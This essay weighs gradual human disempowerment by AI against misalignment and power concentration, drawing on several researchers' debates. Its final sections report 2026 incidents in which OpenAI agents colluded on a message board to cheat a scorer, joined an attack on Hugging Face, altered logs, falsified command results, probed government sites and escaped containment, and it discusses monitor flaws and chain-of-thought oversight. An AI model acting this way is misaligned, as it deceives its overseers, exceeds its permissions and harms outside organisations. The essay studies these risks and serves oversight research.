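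Critch's story suggests one way this could happen. In the version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. People might also forget how to do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing junior staff with AI saves money immediately but threatens the supply of future experts. A ministry that has trained no auditors for twenty years cannot simply hire some when it begins to distrust its software.

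Both obstacles would make it hard to reverse course, but not necessarily impossible, since societies have fought civil wars and rebuilt lost industries. A lasting loss of influence probably also requires automated security forces that can put down any revolt, and supply chains that keep those forces running without human help. Those conditions are harder to meet than an economy in which most people have no job. The argument of Kulveit and co-authors is most persuasive if they are met, because rulers would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so people could not gain influence by withholding it.

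People would not necessarily be poor in such a world. Kulveit and co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence but may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Some readers will consider comfortable but permanent disempowerment much less bad than extinction, and anyone comparing the two pathways has to decide how much worse extinction is.

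### From lost influence to extinction

Critch expects slow decline to end in extinction through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. In the production web, firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, though no firm intends to kill anyone. Chin describes a more direct economic route, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive.

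Some of these routes are more plausible than others. Automated firms could take over farmland and fresh water by outbidding farmers, as cities and factories sometimes do now. Depleting the oxygen would be much harder. At the current rate of fossil fuel burning, using up the atmosphere's supply would take tens of thousands of years, so industry would have to consume oxygen hundreds of times faster to exhaust it within decades. Poisoning the whole planet with pollution might require less growth than that. Critch's 2024 post lists armed conflict as a cause but doesn't describe the war. Automated armies could conceivably fight over minerals while people starve between them, but such a war would also destroy some of the machine economy that was supposed to replace humanity.

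One critic of Christiano's slow scenario has argued that it has less than a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and most of the objections apply equally to the production web. Extinction would have to include isolated peoples in the Amazon, some of whom do not depend on modern technology and would survive its failure. A collapse of civilisation would have to be permanent, and Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years. The critic also expects AI systems to restrain one another, because they would work for different owners and each would run only a small part of the world. An AI employed as a journalist, for example, would readily expose an AI employed as a chief executive. A company whose AI consumed too much oxygen would also face lawsuits and public anger long before anyone suffocated.

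Readers of that argument replied that it describes only the early years, when lawsuits and public anger work because people still control the courts and the media. Later, AI systems with different goals would settle questions about oxygen among themselves, and human objections would count only if some of those systems cared about them. The systems could still find it worthwhile to cooperate despite their different goals, as people do. Another reader compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which people have driven close to extinction without a common plan.

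The chimpanzee comparison is a good reply to the point about coordination. It is also a reply to the point about rivalry, because a balance of power protects only those whom one of the powers wants to protect. European empires competed for centuries, and this did little for the peoples they colonised. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can see the danger coming and vote on how to respond. One reader doubted that governments would ban dangerous uses of AI, since societies have not reacted effectively to the polarising effects of social media. The critic replied that social media do not threaten human survival, and that if Dutch secondary schools could ban smartphones during lessons to help pupils concentrate, governments should be able to ban something far more serious. After the exchange, the critic still considered the scenario unlikely but was less confident about putting an upper limit on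 its probability.

Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why attempts to stop the disaster would fail, and why no group would adapt or survive in some protected place. Showing that the disaster would be severe is not enough, because human populations are scattered and live in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the probability of extinction themselves.

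Critch could meet part of this demand. Unlike a financial crash, damage to the air or the climate would reach scattered populations, and a machine economy that kept growing would eventually need the land where the survivors lived. He would still need to show that it would keep growing on Earth to that point, and that nobody with power would set aside even a small reserve for people. Feeding a few million humans would take a tiny share of an enormous automated economy's output. Those in control might still not provide it, but total indifference among thousands of separate owners and AI systems is a strong assumption. Slow decline is therefore considerably more convincing as a route to permanent disempowerment than as a route to extinction.

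### Young workers and automation

If slow decline has begun, one of the first signs should be employers needing fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in records from ADP, an American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms that employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a large language model could do, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations by age.

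They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 percent smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

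Two details fit the idea that AI is replacing people. Firms have mainly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified the occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude.

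They stress that none of this proves AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The firms in the sample are also larger than average, and all survived the whole period.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. David Deming of Harvard dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The same article cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. The Economic Policy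 Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a partial answer, since the gap they found remains when they control for remote work and has kept widening long after the pandemic. Higher unemployment among non-graduates also does not rule out an additional effect on exposed occupations. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the data are not yet enough to show how much.

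Even a gap caused entirely by AI would be weak evidence of multipolar decline. Employment continued and real wages rose after earlier waves of automation. A 23-year-old who cannot find work as a programmer may become a nurse, and keeps the right to vote either way. Payroll records cannot show whether governments are becoming less responsive, or whether firms could hire people again if they wanted to. The slowdown in junior hiring is most relevant to the worry about lost expertise, but a shortage of experienced staff would appear only after years of reduced hiring.

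### Users who hand over their judgement

A second early sign would be people letting AI decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI to classify the conversations so that people did not have to read them, and checked its ratings against human ratings on a test set. Over 95 percent of the AI ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

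Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them. Users who handed over decisions had Claude write entire messages to their partners and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later told Claude that they regretted it and that the messages had not sounded like them.

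About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This matters for the slow pathway because developers train models partly on what users like, so developers competing for users could reinforce behaviour that weakens users' judgement.

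Among conversations that users gave feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have begun to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a single transcript what a person truly values or does next. Looking for signs of actual harm, they found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and regretted or otherwise misdirected actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report a mistake.

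Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between human-AI teams and gradual disempowerment. Such teams may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace people altogether. If the human members have stopped exercising their own judgement, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study does not test this, since it covers private users of one product and does not follow them over time.

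It is also poorly suited to detecting the delegation that Critch describes. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations, and the first step of the analysis filtered out purely technical uses as irrelevant to disempowerment. That is sensible for the individual user, because a programmer who lets Claude write a billing system has not betrayed any personal values. But the production web grows out of this sort of work, handed over by people who are satisfied with the result.

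## The case that slow decline is not a separate risk

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that slow decline is a separate risk. If people slowly lose their influence, somebody or something else gains it. He argues that in the convincing versions of slow decline, either misaligned AI systems gain the power or a few people do, because they own and direct the AI. He has not found an equally plausible story in which AI serves the people who control it and yet everyone loses influence, including presidents and the heads of AI companies.

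Davidson thinks such a story could be coherent, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He spent a couple of days on *Gradual Disempowerment* and calls his notes "very rough". He gives no calculation for the guess and doesn't say whether he means ten times less likely than each of those outcomes or than both combined. His arguments are more informative than the number, and Kulveit and some of his colleagues have answered them in detail.

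Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in a separate exchange with the same group, though he said he had not read their paper closely. He doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Many people might fare very badly in such a world, but he expects at least some would keep their power.

### Power concentration

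Power concentration means that a few people, not AI systems, hold nearly all power. They still direct the AI, but almost everyone else has lost their say.

This could happen quickly, through an AI-enabled coup. Human soldiers might refuse a president's order to close the legislature, but automated forces built to obey the president would carry it out. Such a coup becomes easier as AI systems get better at following instructions.

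Power could also become concentrated slowly and without a plot, if officials and the owners of capital let the decline that Kulveit and co-authors describe continue. Davidson considers this an important route to power concentration, although he worries more about coups because they could leave power in even fewer hands. If his criticism is right, the decline is still dangerous, but it ends with a small group in control.

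Such a group could keep everyone alive at little expense. Greenblatt puts the cost of feeding humanity at about 1 percent of world output, and that share would shrink as AI enlarged the economy. But everyone else would depend on the group's goodwill. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a model of this dependence. It describes people bargaining with AI over resources, but if AI remains a tool, they would be bargaining with whoever controls it.

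Suppose the controllers could produce a fraction θ of their full output without anyone else's help. They gain from trade only if they give up less than 1 − θ of the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, everyone else needs a tenth of them to live as well as before AI. Trade can secure them that share while θ is below 0.9, provided that a tenth is also enough to keep them working productively. If θ reaches 0.95, the controllers will give up less than 5 percent, and everyone else will be worse off than before AI unless they can threaten serious damage or the controllers care about them. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise as AI improves, but this does not follow from the model.

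Whether power concentration counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts and what the rulers do. A dictatorship that falls after fifty years doesn't count. But obedient AI could make a regime much harder to overthrow, and rulers who permanently excluded everyone else from power would have disempowered nearly all of humanity. Someone who counts that as slow decline will think the slow risk is larger than Davidson does, even if they both expect the same events.

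### Capital income and property rights

The economic dispute is about who would receive the income from AI's work. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that they would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, copies would compete for work until their pay barely covered the computing they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues similarly that, in companies run by AI and owned by people, the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and a human owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims.

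Kulveit replied that ownership may protect people less than it seems to, because it is hard to hold a share of the whole economy while new technology is transforming it. One of his colleagues noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. But the same laws would presumably stop most AI systems from investing too, so the gains would go to well-connected investors, which is a reason to expect power concentration.

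Kulveit's point that property rights matter only while a state enforces them is harder to answer. Davidson objected that this is already true, and Kulveit's colleague answered that people have more to fall back on today. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, they might never recover from a single confiscation. Owners might also keep legal title to their wealth but lose control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

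*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, also warns that governments living on AI revenue could neglect their citizens, and concludes that they should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to. Davidson suggests using such taxes to give everyone capital, with a law requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on yearly political decisions, but they would still need courts to uphold their claims, so the scheme would not fully answer Kulveit. On the economic question, Kulveit's side has shown how most people could lose their income, but not how the owners of capital would lose theirs to AI.

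### How people's share of wealth could shrink

Even with a large growth advantage, AI could take decades to overtake human owners through economic growth alone. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI directs the other 1 percent for its own ends. If the human-directed part grows by 20 percent a year and the AI-directed part by 25 percent, the two are equal after *t* years, where 99 × 1.20^*t* = 1.25^*t*, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.25 ÷ 1.20), or about 113 years. If the AI-directed part grew by 40 percent a year, it would take about 30 years.

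Something would have to maintain the gap for all that time, such as people spending part of their returns while AI reinvested everything. If both earned 25 percent a year and people spent 4 percent of their wealth each year, people's wealth would grow by 20 percent a year. After 113 years it would be nearly a billion times larger, and it is hard to see how people would keep spending 4 percent of it. To produce the wider gap, they would have to spend about 14 percent a year.

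People might also earn less because they insist on checking what their AI does. Davidson doubts they would need to, since an owner can let an AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits. That works if the AI is trustworthy. If it isn't, the earnings lost to checking are a result of misalignment, which supports his view that slow decline depends on misalignment.

Owners could also choose to hand their wealth to AI because they regard it as a worthy successor or believe it deserves its own property. This would not require misalignment or a difference in returns, but very many people would have to give up most of what they have. Governments could stop the relative decline by taxing AI-directed wealth. An annual tax of 4 percent would close the smaller gap, and one of about 14 percent would close the larger.

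A one-time loss matters much less than a lasting difference in growth. Christiano once imagined a world where AI controls 1 percent of resources and uses all of them to influence the future, while people use only a tenth of theirs to do so. AI then has about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent, which is a real loss for people but not one that grows every year.

### Consumer demand and culture

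Davidson expects people who keep their wealth to keep their influence over culture as well, because they will choose what to pay for even if AI produces nearly everything they read and watch. He also expects people who fall for addictive or manipulative products to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to copy those who flourish. He does not claim that this would always work.

Kulveit objected that culture largely forms consumers' preferences, so someone with almost no money can change what a very rich person wants. He gave the example of anonymous political accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who live mainly on what their posts earn. He claimed that these accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would still control this influence because they would own the AI systems that produced culture. But Kulveit's colleague pointed out that media companies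 already publish clickbait because it pays. A company that made its money from clickbait would have its AI produce more of it, regardless of what its shareholders liked to read.

One reader compared the situation to France before the Revolution, when the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to its privileges, because few writers were as witty. The aristocracy might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered it. AI would make wit plentiful, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, their share might be about as engaging as the rest. Audiences who preferred its message could then choose it.

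This is a good reason to doubt that volume alone would decide what people believe. It is less reassuring if people enjoy content that weakens their judgement, and the user ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest they sometimes do.

### Officials and kings

Presidents, ministers and company directors have legal authority over the institutions they lead, and Davidson thinks they would use it to avoid losing power to AI. Kulveit doubts that formal authority would keep giving them real power, and cites the British monarchy as a case where it did not. He also believes that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that institutions would build AI to serve their own interests.

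In an example he gave Greenblatt, someone asks a government's AI for advice and learns that people are gradually losing control, and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The AI cannot help with the reform and offers some tips on mental health instead, because its overseers, which are also AI systems loyal to the government, would treat advice on reform as an illegal attempt to destabilise the state.

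Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit replies that an AI serving the state as a whole would leave the state's leaders with nothing to do but approve its decisions, while an AI serving the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship. He expects both the state and its citizens to resist the second outcome. If they failed, the result would be the power concentration that Davidson predicts.

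The monarchy is also a weaker precedent than it looks. One reader noted that kings lost much of their power through violence. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave way more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI. By analogy, AI would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The reader accepted that persuasion had also helped, because some aristocrats sincerely came to agree with the writers who attacked their privileges. Even so, kings lost power to people who had their own aims and were willing to fight for them, and obedient AI would have no aims of its own.

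### Agreement among a few leaders

A small number of countries and companies lead in AI, so Davidson estimates that dozens of people control it. He doubts that they would compete until they themselves had lost everything, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. Cooperation would also be easier because they would deal with one another repeatedly, and anyone who cheated could expect the others to retaliate. At worst, a leader could stay in a bunker until the competition ended, then take charge of whatever his AI had won.

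Greenblatt thinks that ordinary selfishness would protect some people even without cooperation. Shareholders and officials want to keep their power, so they would ask AI which arrangements threatened it and avoid those. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied by imagining a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but requires that its people be sure to stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the co-author expects it to be Team A, whose people would no longer be in control.

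Greenblatt replied that B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does and let its people decide later how to use the resources. If developers have solved alignment, this puts B at almost no disadvantage, and B wins about half the time. If they haven't, B might pause for a month to work on it, with perhaps a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. It stays ahead after the pause only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. B therefore wins with its people in charge in one sixth of cases (a third times a half).

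Falling from one half to one sixth is a serious loss, but Greenblatt expected B to suffer it only once. His opponent expected safety to keep reducing performance, so that careful teams would fall further and further behind. Greenblatt added that in either case the underlying problem would be B's failure to align its AI and A's indifference to control, and he did not consider this gradual disempowerment.

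Leaders who want to cooperate may still fail to reach an agreement. Kulveit's co-author pointed out that there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. For example, two countries might both benefit from slowing down the automation of their armies, but the stronger wants a freeze that preserves its lead and the weaker wants equal limits. Each would prefer either treaty to none, but both might hold out until it was too late. Davidson himself also points out that before trusting a foreign AI to keep a promise, a country might want its own AI to inspect that AI's training data and code. The other country would refuse to admit an inspector that it had not checked.

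A commenter on Critch's production web story described how bargaining could fail without badly misaligned AI. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that are loyal but poor at bargaining. The systems make threats that trigger automatically and sincerely advise their leaders that this is safe. A crisis triggers the threats, starting a war that destroys civilisation before anyone can intervene. Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that leaders would irrevocably hand nuclear weapons to systems so bad at forecasting a war.

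Leaders have a strong motive to prevent their own deaths but a much weaker one to protect humanity's long-term influence. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if AI would take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to do the same. The argument from coordination is therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction will happen, but a weaker reason to doubt disempowerment that is comfortable for the people who benefit from it.

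### Resistance to slow decline

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would slide into slow decline without resisting. He argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and co-authors include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it down. He does not claim that slow decline reduces to misalignment or power concentration.

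Industrialisation provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks that workers displaced by AI may be better able to organise, because many are highly skilled. People whose livelihoods depended on AI companies could form an opposing bloc. The outcome would probably also differ between countries. The European Union might cushion the loss of jobs and China might control deployment more tightly, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. People might even rebel before AI could displace them, because they expected it to.

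Jedlička's examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and he acknowledges that a government that suppresses a revolt can be stronger for decades afterwards. Success would depend largely on whether people rebelled before or after the state had automated its police. A defeated revolt would also leave power with whoever commanded the forces that put it down, so it could turn a slow decline into power concentration.

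### Where an aligned firm would harm its shareholders

In Critch's production web scenario, automated firms trade with one another until they have used up the resources that people need. Christiano asked him where in this story a firm aligned with its shareholders acts against them. Competition might force the firm to automate completely and reinvest nearly all its earnings, but that does not explain why shareholders would lose their say over how the accumulated wealth was eventually used. If oxygen were running out, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board and work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the firms in the story were simply misaligned.

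Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes other companies would stop cutting back on meetings, but the boards fail to agree on a limit, and antitrust law may make agreement harder.

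He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If each of a million decisions had a 99.99 percent chance of going right, the chance that all of them would go right would be practically zero. This calculation overstates the usual danger of errors, because companies can notice and correct many of their mistakes, but it matters more if they no longer hold the meetings where they would catch them.

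Christiano was not persuaded, because he considered an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving away from what the board really wants to be a typical case of misalignment. A reader suggested that the two men might disagree about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could check the AI in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned at the start, and competition would be the main problem. If checking took nearly as much work as training the AI, Christiano's description would fit better.

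Another reader observed that companies can already harm their shareholders while raising the value of their shares. A factory might increase its profits by polluting the town where one of its investors lives, so that she gains money but loses her health. This partly answers Christiano, since firms could serve their owners' financial interests while harming them in other ways. But governments do restrain polluters. Shulman argued that the leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that aligned advisers would warn those powers in time. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

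### Whether partial alignment could last

Davidson takes one kind of slow decline more seriously than the rest. In it, AI systems do not seek power but serve people imperfectly, perhaps by flattering them or by working well only where someone can check the results. When he tried to make the best case for it, he imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In this scenario, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that delivers a little value to its owner and diverts more than 99 percent to aims that no person shares. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that an AI that wants paperclips has as good a claim to resources as anyone. He found the story more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely.

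Davidson mainly doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for the years a slow decline would take. In that time, companies could put millions of AI researchers to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If these researchers were aligned enough to make some progress, they would help build better aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they were too misaligned for that, they might be sabotaging the work, which would be ordinary power-seeking. They might instead be making no real effort, but then nothing would stop people from noticing and trying to correct them. Davidson therefore expects AI to become either well aligned or dangerously power-seeking, although he accepts that partial alignment could persist.

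The argument assumes that companies would adopt better alignment once they had it. Kulveit's co-author expects aligned systems to perform worse. If so, competition could keep companies from using them. Mohseni derives a related result for a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. In that population, alignment lasts only if someone reliably penalises the misaligned variants, such as developers retiring them or customers no longer using them.

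Customers may not do this if they like the product. Davidson himself suggests that companies might stop offering truthful AI because its warnings made them look bad, and might deceive themselves about having done so. He thinks their employees would still want truthful systems for their own work. His argument is strongest where an AI's faults annoy its customers, who will demand a solution, and weaker where the fault is flattery or harm that appears only decades later.

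### What "aligned" means

Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, Kulveit thinks slow decline could happen without misalignment or power concentration. But he agrees that alignment would prevent the decline if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection.

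Davidson replied that he would be much less worried about slow decline than about power-seeking AI even if AI met only the lower standard. Someone pointed out that such AI would presumably not seek power either. He agreed, and explained that he was comparing his worry about slow decline in that world with his overall worry about power-seeking. His ranking therefore leaves open which risk would be larger once developers had met the lower standard. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* addresses that situation, calling slow decline a major problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats.

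An AI can also meet the lower standard while helping someone act on bad judgement. Suppose a minister asks an AI to defend a popular policy and not to mention its long-term drawbacks. The AI complies, and thirty years later the country has lost control of its economy because of the policy. The AI was aligned by the lower standard, because it did what he wanted and he approved of the result at the time, but not by a stricter one, because he never wanted that outcome. An AI that insisted on warning him might have prevented it, but its developers would then have decided which of his wishes mattered most. He might also have switched to a competitor's AI that didn't warn him.

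## Whether the first powerful AI systems can be overseen

In the discussion under Critch's 2024 post, one commenter saw no strong reason to think that early loss of control was the larger risk, partly because overseeing near-term AI "might be technically easy". The commenter agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible, but thought people could prevent one fairly easily if they were scared enough, and that they probably would be. The commenter had the impression that Critch held a similar view.

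Kokotajlo replied that company leaders were already using AI in their own research as fast as they could, and he thought they were too eager for an intelligence explosion to be deterred. A participant questioned whether they were moving that fast, because a recent OpenAI evaluation suggested that companies could get much more research out of their models than they were getting. The answer was that outsiders cannot see what a company is preparing, and that a company might sensibly wait for better models before trying to get more research out of them.

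The exchange mixes three questions. Can overseers notice and stop a misbehaving AI? Will methods that work on today's AI still work on systems capable of taking over? And will developers and governments do what oversight requires, including halting development when the methods fail? A company could lose control because it refused to slow down despite excellent monitoring, or because it was willing to stop but never learned that it needed to. In 2024, people had to answer these questions mostly by argument. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence, and the best-documented is an attack that OpenAI's systems carried out in July.

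### The Hugging Face attack

About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI later let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

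Each agent was meant to work separately. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board after deciding it could not solve its exercise legitimately. More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours, and they quickly found a way to cheat that worked on every exercise. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

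By then the agents could produce the answers. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. According to their written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

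This is strong evidence for one part of the case for early loss of control, the claim that training can produce systems that cheat persistently and try to hide it. It also bears on Patel's objection that an AI seeking a perfect score could break into its developer's servers, record one and stop. The July agents seem to have wanted little more than a score, but they entered another company's systems in pursuit of it. Patel also doubted that separate systems would join one conspiracy. Hundreds of agents did so here, but a single internal OpenAI model accounted for about 95 percent of the activity, so the attack provides little evidence about whether models from rival companies would cooperate.

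The evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake is much weaker. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. In a representative example of the most severe cases, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description. Readers of the full report noticed that one agent had recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had helped to start the attack but vetoed a plan to manipulate people.

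The exercises may also have encouraged the behaviour. Agents were instructed to hack, and one reader, citing the report, said that they could not break into 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in the intended way. An agent doing ordinary office work would probably meet fewer tasks that it could not complete as intended. But developers cannot guarantee that every task they set has an honest solution, and companies want agents that keep trying when a task is hard.

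### Detecting misbehaviour and stopping it

OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. So for about two months, OpenAI either did not notice the boards or did not act effectively on them.

Other incidents also took time to come out. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Other agents found keys that developers use to reach Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. The Commission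 said that no nonpublic information had been accessed, and the Department found no sign of effects on its website or databases.

The outside AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number partly reflects a more thorough search, since OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since July. It also means that the organisations concerned had not been told about many of the incidents until the review.

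The best evidence that overseers can cope is their response to the July attack. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the attack and restricted even its own researchers' access to it. The investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened because the records survived. Agents had tried to alter those records and changed some logs, but the investigators did not see them change the original source of the transcripts. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the displayed result of a command. The examples of this that the investigators saw were all easy-to-notice tests.

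OpenAI reacted faster in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training on 1 October.

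In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said these tests also provided evidence that its existing protections worked. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Agents found several ways out of containment, but this suggests that escaping without the monitors noticing was harder. The claim doesn't rule out that a more determined agent could do it, and OpenAI was assessing its own monitors.

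The outside reviewers METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

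The problem probably extends beyond one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to PulseAugur's *METR*, an AI-written summary, the report's main finding was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, operating without the developer's permission, but could not have sustained them against serious countermeasures. The July attack fits the second part of this finding fairly well. It was large, but the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could turn off the model once it understood what was happening.

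The evidence therefore supports the commenter's optimism about stopping misbehaviour better than their optimism about noticing it. A developer is well placed to stop misbehaving systems if it knows which ones they are and still controls the computers they run on. But in 2026, OpenAI sometimes took weeks or months to find out which systems were misbehaving.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This gives overseers a way to learn why an AI did something. The July investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. Without it, they would have had much more trouble telling an attempt to fool the scorer from an attempt to steal from Hugging Face.

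METR had used the same method on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately performing below its ability. METR warned that extending this approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

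The July investigation shows how much work oversight can take. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of the full report, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not read everything themselves, so they used AI. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's public prices, or roughly $300 per transcript. A company can afford that after a major incident, but not for every task its agents perform. Routine monitoring looks for fewer things, though, and should cost far less.

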